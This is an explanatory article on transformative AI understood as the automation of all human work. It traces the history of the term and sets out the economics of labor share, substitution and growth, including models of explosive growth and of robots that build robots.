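# Transformative AI as the automation of all human work

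## Where the idea comes from and the economics it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that lets machines do every economically valuable task without human help. The machines include robots and software, so the definition covers bricklaying, nursing and laboratory science as well as office work. Economists have come to favor this definition, but many other writers use the term in an older, looser sense, for any AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

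### History of the term

Economists were thinking about machines that could do all human work long before anyone spoke of transformative AI. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labor. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) traces economists' awareness of the possibility back at least to Simon, and treats his failed prediction as a reason for caution about predicting when it will happen.

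The phrase took on its usual meaning in philanthropy. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what kind of AI it had in mind. Karnofsky began by asking which developments in history had mattered most, and settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Transformative AI was then any AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as one of those. Since this leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would qualify:

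- AI systems that could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of world wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its center, if it advances far enough to be the main driver of such a transition

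For science and for paid work, the test is what AI could do alone, whether or not people let it. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside such systems and speed them up. The list also doesn't strictly imply the short definition, because Karnofsky judged only that AI meeting one of the descriptions would "quite likely" bring about the transition.

Other existing terms defined advanced AI by comparison with the human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term because a system could lack most human abilities and still transform the world. AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial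 Revolution did, even if it were poor at everything else. Narrower systems like this could carry different risks and benefits from a superintelligence. They also add ways transformative AI could arrive, which Karnofsky considered when he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of it by 2036.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change this meant. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound modest. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, replied with charts of six measures across recorded history:

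- life expectancy at birth
- gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) per person
- the share of people living in extreme poverty
- energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials people draw on each day
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technological power in general
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six charts bend sharply after the Industrial Revolution. The effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars look small by comparison. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the longer study behind the charts, Muehlhauser puts average life expectancy at 25 to 30 years before industrialization, and its peak by 2000 about 36 years above the earlier peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. The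 data are rough. The energy and war-making series cover only the leading regions of East and West, and no long-run record of happiness or trust exists. Muehlhauser also concedes that it is hard to prove the Industrial Revolution caused the change. Still, income rose thirtyfold or more, so the increase would be large even if the estimates were well off.

The comparison does not require the whole change to arrive quickly. Muehlhauser meant that developments in AI might largely settle the outcome within a few decades, much as the course of industrialization may have been settled by 1810, before most of its effects had appeared.

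Writers still used the term in different senses. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that some applied "transformative" to AI already in use, and others to a change on the scale of electricity. They proposed "radically transformative AI" for anything comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which would have left "transformative AI" for effects like those of electricity or the internal combustion engine. One of the earlier definitions they collected required AI to replace people in half of economically useful work, which is close to Karnofsky's threshold of half of world wages.

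Economists later changed the definition from automating most work to automating all of it, as successive versions of one survey show. In 2020, Trammell and Korinek covered any large effect of AI on growth, wages or workers' share of income. Their 2023 version, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, called AI transformative in the sense that it might end the long stability of growth, workers' share of income, or both. Their September 2025 revision starts from systems that "can automate essentially all work". Similarly, the organizers of a Stanford conference that month told economists to assume that AI at the level of the world's brightest minds already existed, and to work out what followed for their own specialties, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies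 for the Times of Transformative AI*, included "every economically valuable task" in the definition.

The reason for the stricter threshold is that, as long as production needs some human work, the number of people can limit output no matter how many machines there are. Not everyone uses this threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "transformative AI" to paths to 2030 on which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work. The mildest of these paths adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

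### Basic economic terms

A neighborhood bakery can illustrate most of the economics. A *task* is one piece of work, such as kneading dough. An *occupation* is the bundle of tasks that makes up a job. A baker also judges when a loaf is done, orders flour and helps couples choose a wedding cake. A mixer automates the kneading but not these other tasks, so the occupation remains.

*Capital* means things people build to produce other things. In the bakery, it includes the mixer, the ovens and the shop. In the wider economy, it also includes robots, chips and data centers. Money in the till is not capital in this sense, but an oven bought with it is. Capital differs from labor because output can be turned into more capital. The owner can spend last year's profit on a second oven, but profit can't create another adult baker within a year. If robots could do the baking, the number of human bakers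 would no longer limit how much an economy could bake.

The *labor share* is the part of income that pays for human work. If the bakery has $300,000 left after paying for flour and power, and $180,000 of that goes to wages, its labor share is 60 percent. The owners of capital get the rest. The usual long-run figure for the United States is also about 60 percent. Economists have long treated a roughly constant labor share and roughly constant growth in output per person as basic regularities of industrial economies, and they call these the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor.

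Recent American figures fit the rule less well. The official series, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, is workers' compensation divided by the current-dollar value of output. It stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Claims about the labor share depend on the measure used. Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, for example, were 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The whole decline can't be attributed to AI, because only about one of the eleven points lost since 2000 was lost in the year to mid-2026, and the series does not identify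 a cause for that one either.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise it by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek give left and right shoes as the extreme case of zero elasticity, since nobody buys extra left shoes when their price falls. Inputs are *gross complements* if their elasticity is below one and *gross substitutes* if it is above one.

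The dividing line is one because below it, the owners of a good that becomes more abundant earn a smaller share of total income, and above it they earn a larger share. Food and other goods are poor substitutes for each other, so as food became plentiful, its price fell faster than its quantity rose, and households spent a smaller share of their income on it. Factory goods easily replace handmade ones, so when factories multiplied their output, people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods.

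Capital and labor follow the same logic. A standard formula for total output *Y* is

*Y* = [(*AK*)^ρ + (*BL*)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, *A* and *B* are the efficiency of each, and ε is the elasticity. (At exactly one the formula takes another form, in which each input's share of income is fixed.) Take an economy where labor earns half of all income, then multiply its capital by 100 and keep the number of workers the same:

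| Elasticity of substitution | Output rises by a factor of | Labor share goes from 50 percent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 30 | 9 percent |
| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 1 percent |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, adding machines can never more than double output, because workers are the scarce input and nearly all income goes to them. If it is 2, machines could keep producing without any workers. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity today at no higher than one. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. This definition is close to full automation, but it describes how the economy as a whole behaves rather than whether each task is automated.

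Output can grow without more workers or machines. If the bakers find a better order for the morning's work and get 5 percent more bread from the same staff and ovens, *total factor productivity* has risen by 5 percent. For a whole economy, economists estimate productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth. Suppose capital grows by 3 percent, labor by 1 percent and output by 2.5 percent, and capital earns a third of income. Capital then contributes a third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point, and labor contributes two thirds of 1 percent, or about 0.7 points. The remaining 0.8 points are productivity growth. This remainder includes the effects of new technology and better methods, as well as errors in measuring everything else.

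Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates grow large over time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) advise people to decide how much richer they expect the world to be in 15 years before working out the yearly growth rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the current rate in advanced economies.

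| Yearly growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |

These are averages. Moll and Imas point out that if growth picks up gradually, the later years have to be faster still to reach the same level. On the GDP figures that Muehlhauser used, world output per person rose nearly tenfold between 1900 and 2000, or about 2.3 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, the same rise would take just under 15 years. That would be fast growth at a steady rate, whereas in *explosive growth* the yearly rate itself keeps climbing, for instance from 3 percent to 6 and then to 12.

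## What counts as automating all human work

Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that allows "unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans". Such AI would automate all human labor "if implemented", so it can meet the definition before anyone puts it to work.

### The conditions

The word "every" applies to tasks, so a machine that could do most of an occupation's tasks would not be enough. *The Turing Trap* (2022), by Erik Brynjolfsson, gives the example of a radiologist, who has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms. Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had earlier reviewed 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in many of them, but not all of the tasks in any. That result predates today's AI models, so it is a poor guide to their abilities.

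"Unaided" means that no person takes part in doing the task. If a doctor has to check every scan that a program reads, the program is a tool, even if the doctor almost never changes the result. Growiec and colleagues also give a mathematical version. In their model every machine needs instructions, which come from people or from AI. The total supply of instructions *S* is

*S* = [β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω]^(1/ω)

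where *H* is human thinking work, *AI* is the work of AI systems, β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω plays the part that ρ played in the formula for capital and labor. Now take the people away by letting *H* fall to zero. If ω is below zero, *S* falls to zero too, and the machines stop no matter how much AI there is. If ω is above zero, *S* shrinks but stays positive, and production continues. Transformative AI corresponds to an ω above zero.

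"Better" is the hardest part of the definition to defend, because it doesn't specify whether machines must beat the average plumber or the best one, and it ignores cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, uses a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

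But a machine can replace people without being better than them. A translation program slightly worse than a human translator would take over a lot of translation if it cost a thousandth as much. Machines don't have to be better in the formula above either, since production continues without human work whenever ω is above zero. Machines that can do every task without help, about as well as people do now, are enough for full automation.

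### Feasible, cost-effective and realized automation

"If implemented" separates what machines could do from what they actually do. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out this difference task by task. (Restrepo calls the technology AGI, although it covers physical work too, and keeps "transformative AI" for any AI that significantly changes the economy.) For each kind of work,

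amount done = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the computing power that goes into it, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one person. If α is infinite for some task, no amount of computing will get it done. Restrepo's premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every task. Full automation is then *feasible*.

The computing needed to automate all work can be finite but still enormous. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the world's computers had a combined peak capacity of about 10^21 in 2023. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, all those computers together would have replaced 1,000 people on the higher estimate for a brain. They would have replaced 100,000 on the lower estimate, so in either case almost everyone would have kept their job even though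 full automation was feasible.

Full automation is *cost-effective* when a machine costs less than a person for every task. Trammell and Korinek show that an economy can reach this point without any improvement in its robots. Imagine a country that can spend its savings either on ordinary equipment or on robots that each do one person's work. At first, equipment is the better buy. As the country gets richer, each worker has more equipment to use, so another piece of equipment adds relatively little. Workers become more productive and their wages rise, which makes a robot that can stand in for one more valuable. In the model, the country starts building robots once

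capital per worker > price of a robot × *a*/(1 − *a*)

where *a* is capital's share of income when nobody uses robots. If *a* is one third, the right-hand side is half the price of a robot. With robots at $400,000 each, the country would start building them when it had more than $200,000 of capital per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Their argument gives no date, and it relies on wages continuing to rise until then.

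Full automation is *realized* when machines do all the tasks. This requires employers to buy the machines, customers to accept them, and the law to permit them. A country could ban machine doctors even if they were cheaper and better than human ones. Grace and colleagues told the researchers in their survey to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people but not to be in use. For single tasks, such as folding laundry, they used a test that is much easier to judge than whether α is finite. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would want to.

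### Hard cases

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) sorts the advantages people may keep over machines into physical skill, personal relationships, institutional authority, and judgment that comes from experience. Some of these advantages come from limits on what machines can do, while others depend on what people want or allow.

Automating all human work includes physical work, such as crawling under a sink, finding the leak and loosening a corroded nut. AI that could explain the repair perfectly but had no robot to carry it out would not qualify, even if a homeowner could follow its spoken instructions, because a person would still be doing the physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery a job requires, and counts the energy this uses along with the computing. Growiec and colleagues allow that physical work may take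 longer to automate than cognitive work, in which case manual workers could gain for a while at the expense of office workers. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected something similar. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, one of the longest waits among 39 tasks.

Other definitions cover only non-physical work. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organization METR, uses the term AGI for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". AI could meet that standard even if humans still did all the plumbing.

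Whether a machine can do a therapist's work depends on what the client is paying for. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. If a system had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew the client perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour, Restrepo doubts that many people would still insist on a human. Restrepo also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a superb machine doctor because it lacked warmth. The human touch would then make α high for therapy, but not infinite. This is persuasive for clients who mainly want to get better, but if a client wants another person to understand them, the machine has not done the task at all, because extra computing doesn't make it a person.

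Sport raises the same problem more clearly. A motorcycle already beats every sprinter over 100 meters, but nobody thinks it has automated sprinting, because spectators pay to see what a human body can do. If "every economically valuable task" includes running in front of a crowd, full automation is impossible by definition. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by telling people to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury. With this exception, full automation is possible even if there are still professional athletes.

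Trammell and Korinek cite a list by Korinek of services, including sports and the arts, for which people might stay in demand after full automation. They compare such work with keeping horses. Motor vehicles took over most of what horses did, but total spending on horses has not approached zero.

The exception needs a limit, or members of almost any occupation could claim it. One possible test is whether customers who later learn that a machine did the work still got what they paid for. A patient who recovered from depression has still recovered, even if the deception is upsetting, but a crowd that learns the winner of a marathon was a robot has not seen what it paid to see. Under this test, most therapy would count as work that machines can do, and most sport would not.

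Much of a priest's week goes on ordinary work, such as preparing sermons, visiting the sick and keeping the parish accounts. The sacraments are harder to classify. If a church teaches that only an ordained human can perform them, being human is part of the service, and the exception covers it. Another congregation might accept a machine and keep its priest only as long as it preferred a human. That case would depend on the condition "if implemented". Korinek's list includes religious services, but it is a conjecture about what people will want and doesn't settle which view is right. With the exception in place, full automation can be feasible on either view.

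Suppose a machine could do a judge's work unaided, weighing evidence, applying the law and writing a decision. Its decisions still wouldn't bind anyone if the law reserved that authority for humans. But a legislature can change the law, so the rule limits what machines are allowed to do, not what they are able to do. "If implemented" therefore covers this case as well. It also covers the case where a human judge has to sign whatever the machine writes, because the signature gives permission without adding to the reasoning. Someone who believes that only a fellow citizen has the right to punish would disagree, and would put the judge in the same category as the juror. To Restrepo, judicial work may be "supplementary", meaning that the economy could keep growing even if the amount of such work stayed fixed, with its price remaining within bounds. If so, keeping human judges for any reason would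 not hold the economy back.

A parent who looks after a toddler at home is unpaid, and GDP leaves the work out, although a nursery worker earns a wage for doing many of the same things. Whether the parent's work counts depends on the meaning of "economically valuable". Since some people do childcare for pay, machines would have to be able to feed, wash and watch over a toddler, wherever this takes place. The half-of-wages test that Karnofsky proposed gives the parent's hours no weight, because it counts only wages. Korinek's list includes childcare among the services in which people may go on wanting human connection, which would move part of it into the exception. What a child gets from being with its own parent is not for sale, so it falls outside the definition.

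A person who sets the goals is a harder case, because it is unclear whether "unaided" rules that out. OpenAI is trying to automate AI research, but its leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

Machines can take instructions from a customer and still count as working unaided. A homeowner who picks out a new tap isn't doing plumbing, and a good human plumber would also ask which one to install. But a chief executive is paid to decide what a company will make next year, so machines would have to be able to do that too. Restrepo gives decision making as an example of work that the economy needs in order to keep growing, and that machines would therefore eventually do. Altman and Pachocki describe a future they would choose, which is compatible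 with machines being able to make the decisions. If people kept control anyway, full automation would be feasible but not realized. Korinek's list includes a similar role, in which humans oversee AI and have the final word on its values.

Finally, "every task" may or may not include jobs that do not yet exist. *The Turing Trap* contains a thought experiment in which machines take over the work of the ancient Greeks. Productivity would have soared, and the Greeks could have lived in leisure. But machines that could only herd sheep and make pots would not have produced vaccines or telephones, and people would have had to do any new kinds of work themselves. Karnofsky's half-of-wages test can be checked because it covers only the tasks of 2016, but machines could pass it while people were busy with newer work. The stricter reading, which requires machines to be able to do new kinds of work as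 they appear, suits full automation better, because otherwise the economy could still depend on people for new work. However, nobody can test whether machines meet this requirement for jobs that no one has thought of yet.

### Rival definitions

Karnofsky's half-of-wages test requires much less than full automation. Weighting tasks by wages has the odd effect of counting an hour of a surgeon's work in a rich country far more than an hour of farm work in a poor one. His alternative of counting full-time jobs avoids this. He also expected AI with such broad abilities to far surpass people in at least some fields.

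If people used the machines, full automation would normally meet Trammell and Korinek's test for transformative AI, which is that capital can drive growth on its own. Partial automation might meet it too. Growth could take off if machines could build more machines without human help, even if haircuts and restaurant meals still needed people.

Other writers define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) cites Ajeya Cotra's definition of it as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Output would double in about 3.8 years at 20 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Davidson calls any growth above 30 percent a year "explosive," whether or not the rate keeps rising.

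*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, makes the 30 percent threshold more precise. World output in a given year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 90 a year later, that 50 percent growth wouldn't count, because output would still be below its old peak.

Some definitions set lower thresholds. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth at least three- to fivefold, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If productivity growth were 0.8 percent a year, it would have to reach 2.4 to 4 percent. METR's list of AGI definitions includes world growth of 10 percent a year and $100 billion in profits.

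Growth thresholds are easier to check than a claim that AI can do every task, because statistical offices already measure output. But the offices can confirm that growth has crossed a threshold only after it happens, and readers could not tell from the figures which work still needed people. Growth also depends on many things besides what AI can do, including regulation and the supply of energy.

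AI companies mostly define their goal by what AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" is close to "unaided", but "most" could still leave a great deal of work to humans. In 2026 Altman published new company principles that put less weight on AGI (Heise, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

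Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers the term "powerful AI" and describes it by a list of properties:

- it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering
- it can do anything a person can do through a computer, with more skill than the most capable people
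- it works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs it
- it has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer
- its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or as a team

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Agrawal and colleagues gave economists the phrase as one description of transformative AI. But powerful AI could exist before all human work was automated, for example before anyone had built a robot able to fix a sink. Amodei points out that powerful AI might also design robots and speed up research on them, so the delay might be short.

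Superintelligence is a higher standard than powerful AI, but both terms concern only thinking, so a superintelligent machine might be unable to lift a box. Usage of this term also varies. Restrepo reserves it for AGI that has improved itself to levels far beyond human intelligence.

Four imagined systems bring out the differences:

- The *remote worker* beats the best people at everything they can do through a computer, and its owner can run millions of fast copies. There are no robots for it to control.
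- The *AI researcher* can do all the work of developing better AI, but nothing else.
- The *average robots* match the typical worker in every occupation, including office jobs and science, for a tenth of the wage.
- The *banned system* can do every job far better and more cheaply than people, using robots where necessary, but the law keeps it out of most jobs.

| Definition | Remote worker | AI researcher | Average robots | Banned system |
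|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible full automation | No | No | Yes, if "better" is dropped | Yes |
| Half of 2016 wages | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capital drives growth alone | Probably not | No | Yes | Not during the ban |
| World growth of 20 to 30 percent | Unclear | Not by itself | Likely | Unlikely during the ban |
| AGI in the 2018 charter | Unclear | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Powerful AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
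| Superintelligence | Borderline | No | No | Yes |

Whether the remote worker would satisfy the wage test and the charter depends on how much of the world's paid work people can do through a computer. The remote worker's effect on growth depends on how much the remaining physical work would hold the economy back.

The average robots could put every worker out of a job without being exceptional at anything. They fail the tests for powerful AI and superintelligence, which were designed to identify great intellectual ability. They probably fail the charter's test too, since they match people and outperform them only on price. For anyone mainly interested in wages, these robots are at least as worrying as a brilliant machine that costs more than the people it could replace.

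The banned system meets every definition based on ability but probably neither definition based on growth. Whether it counts as transformative depends on whether the word describes the technology or its effect on the world.

The AI researcher meets none of the definitions in the table, but it might build systems that meet all of them. If those systems then transformed the world, the AI researcher could qualify under Karnofsky's separate description of AI that does the work of scientists.

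### What a strict "all" gains and loses

Requiring machines to be able to do every task removes the need to measure what share of work they can do. A threshold of half would mean deciding whether to count jobs, hours or wages, and which year's economy to use, but none of these choices matters when the threshold is all work. The claim that machines can do every task is also easy to refute, because a single paid task they cannot do unaided is enough, unless the only difficulty is that customers want a human. The threshold also marks a real economic boundary, since production could continue beyond it even if every worker stayed at home.

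The same strictness makes the definition awkward to use. It would exclude a world in which machines did everything except one obscure craft that no robot had mastered. It would also be hard to confirm that the threshold had been reached, since this would mean checking thousands of tasks, some of them rare or badly documented. The threshold might come too late to help governments much with planning, because machines that could do most work would already have changed the labor market. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for European Union policymakers, instead uses a broad definition based on radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power".

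Until all work is automated, a graded scale would be more informative than a yes-or-no test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention AI systems that can do 50, 90 or 99 percent of economically feasible tasks. But a percentage doesn't show which tasks are left. If machines could do everything except repair power lines, that task would be a tiny part of all work, but the economy would still stop without people to do it.

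Growiec and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their model by requiring only that AI can do every *essential* task. Restrepo makes a similar distinction. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure, has to expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may not be bottlenecks. If only essential tasks count, the obscure craft no longer prevents work from being considered fully automated. But someone then has to decide which tasks are essential, and Restrepo warns that the answer will depend on what people in the future want and what problems they face.

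## How full automation would change economic growth

In many models, full automation leads to much faster economic growth. Output today depends on human work, and investment cannot produce more adults. Machines that could do every task would replace people in production and could also build more machines. An economy could then invest its output in machines, use them to produce more output, and repeat the process without waiting for people to be born or trained.

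### The simplest case

Capital and labor are currently complements, so investment alone soon brings diminishing returns. A bakery with three bakers gains a lot from a second oven but almost nothing from a tenth. Trammell and Korinek explain that rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive every year, which keeps additional capital useful.

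At the opposite extreme, machines replace workers perfectly:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *B* is what one worker produces in a year and *A* is what one unit of capital produces. If all capital consisted of robots, and they made nothing but robots, *A* would be the number that one robot could build in a year. Suppose people save a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by *sY* − *dK*. Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

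growth of capital = *sA* − *d* + *sBL*/*K*

The number of workers is fixed, so the last term shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates. Capital growth settles at *sA* − *d*, which does not depend on the number of workers. Output ends up growing at the same rate, because machines produce nearly all of it.

With a saving rate of 0.4 and a depreciation rate of 0.1, growth is 10 percent a year if *A* is 0.5 (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1) and 30 percent if *A* is 1.

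| Yearly output per unit of capital (*A*) | Growth if people save 20 percent | Growth if people save 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 30 percent | 70 percent |

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. If machines produce little, or people save little, the new machines only replace the ones that wear out.

Growth is fast but steady if *A* is constant, and becomes explosive if *A* keeps rising. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent a year, with a saving rate of 40 percent. Growth is 30 percent at first, 39 percent after ten years, 49 percent after twenty and 70 percent after thirty-five. Trammell and Korinek expect *A* to rise, because once workers are no longer the scarce input, inventors gain more from improving machines than from making workers more productive. Even then, output in the model stays finite on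 any given date unless a bigger economy also makes technology improve faster, for example because machines do the research.

Trammell and Korinek also analyze a case where machines build machines without human help but consumer goods still need workers. If capital grows by 30 percent a year and has a one-third weight in making consumer goods, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. They consider this only a technical possibility, because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods to be exactly one. If it were lower, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back.

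### Land, energy and materials

The simple equation leaves out land, ores and everything else that neither people nor machines can make more of. To include them, Trammell and Korinek use

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*)^α *W*^(1 − α)

where *W* is a fixed stock of natural resources, *F* combines capital and labor, and *A* is now the productivity of the whole economy. Once machines can do all the work, *F* grows in line with capital. The exponent α is then the share of income that goes to capital, and the remainder goes to the owners of resources. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

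*g*_Y = *g*_A + α*g*_Y, which gives *g*_Y = *g*_A/(1 − α)

where *g* stands for a growth rate. The same formula describes an economy today if labor, rather than land, is the input that stays fixed. Capital's share is then about 33 percent, and productivity growth of 1 percent a year produces output growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines took over labor's share too, and resources earned 5 percent of income, α would be 95 percent. Productivity growth of 1 percent would then produce output growth of 20 percent.

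A fixed resource makes growth steady where it would otherwise keep accelerating, and growth eventually stops if productivity stops rising. The growth rate depends heavily on the share of income that goes to resources, and a share of 10 percent would halve growth from 20 percent to 10. Trammell and Korinek put the share below 5 percent today and see no clear rise. But the formula assumes that the share would stay the same in an economy hundreds of times larger. If machines and resources were gross complements, a growing share of income would go to resources, and growth would fall to the rate at which technology increased the output from a given amount of them. Studies of energy are somewhat reassuring, because they often find that firms struggle to replace it in the short run but manage much better over longer periods.

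The economy is far from its physical limits. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu add that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and conclude that the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold before land or energy stopped it, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, however, that growth would take less than 18 years.

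Some materials would run short sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hundredfold increase in energy use, with the energy supplied by solar panels covering an area equal to 2 percent of the oceans. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the total in known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones. Ordinary rock holds far more copper at very low concentrations, and engineers might find substitutes, so the constraint is mostly cost.

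### Whether people would save enough

A saving rate of 20 percent is normal in Western countries, and some East Asian countries have reached 40 percent. Nobody knows how full automation would change these rates. High returns would reward saving, but people who expected to be much richer soon might prefer to spend. Income would also move from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more of what they earn. Trammell and Korinek show that if *A* keeps rising, saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

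Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much saving would be enough for growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, even if technology stood still. They find that the cost *c* of the hardware and electricity that replace one worker must satisfy

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

At 2023 hardware prices, and with a mid-range estimate of how much computing the human brain does, *c* is about $15,000 and a saving rate of 20 percent is just enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing, *c* is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Cheaper chips would eventually solve this problem. At the cited rate of halving every two and a half years, prices would take a little over eight years to fall tenfold.

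The $15,000 does not include the cost of a robot body. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000, and the required saving rate would exceed 80 percent if every worker needed one. A robot that worked day and night could cover the shifts of about four people, which would lower the required rate to around 40 percent. Automating office work would therefore require much less saving than automating physical work, and cheap robots matter as much as cheap computing.

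### Robots that build robots

Factories that could make more factories and robots without human labor might set off an *industrial explosion*, a rapid and lasting acceleration in physical production. Its speed depends on how fast machinery can reproduce itself, which economists can estimate from existing data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machinery needs steel, and a new steelworks needs machinery and concrete. Binder combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. In the simple model, this rate is *A* − *d*, the growth rate when people save everything.

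*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical account, starts with the case where labor is free and then adds one cost at a time. The table gives the paper's growth rates as doubling times for physical output.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time with plants run as now | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
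| Harder mining, replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference. A doubling time of 3.0 years means growth of about 26 percent a year, slightly below the 30 percent threshold, while 2.2 years means about 38 percent. Both rates are far above any in the historical record, even though Binder assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires.

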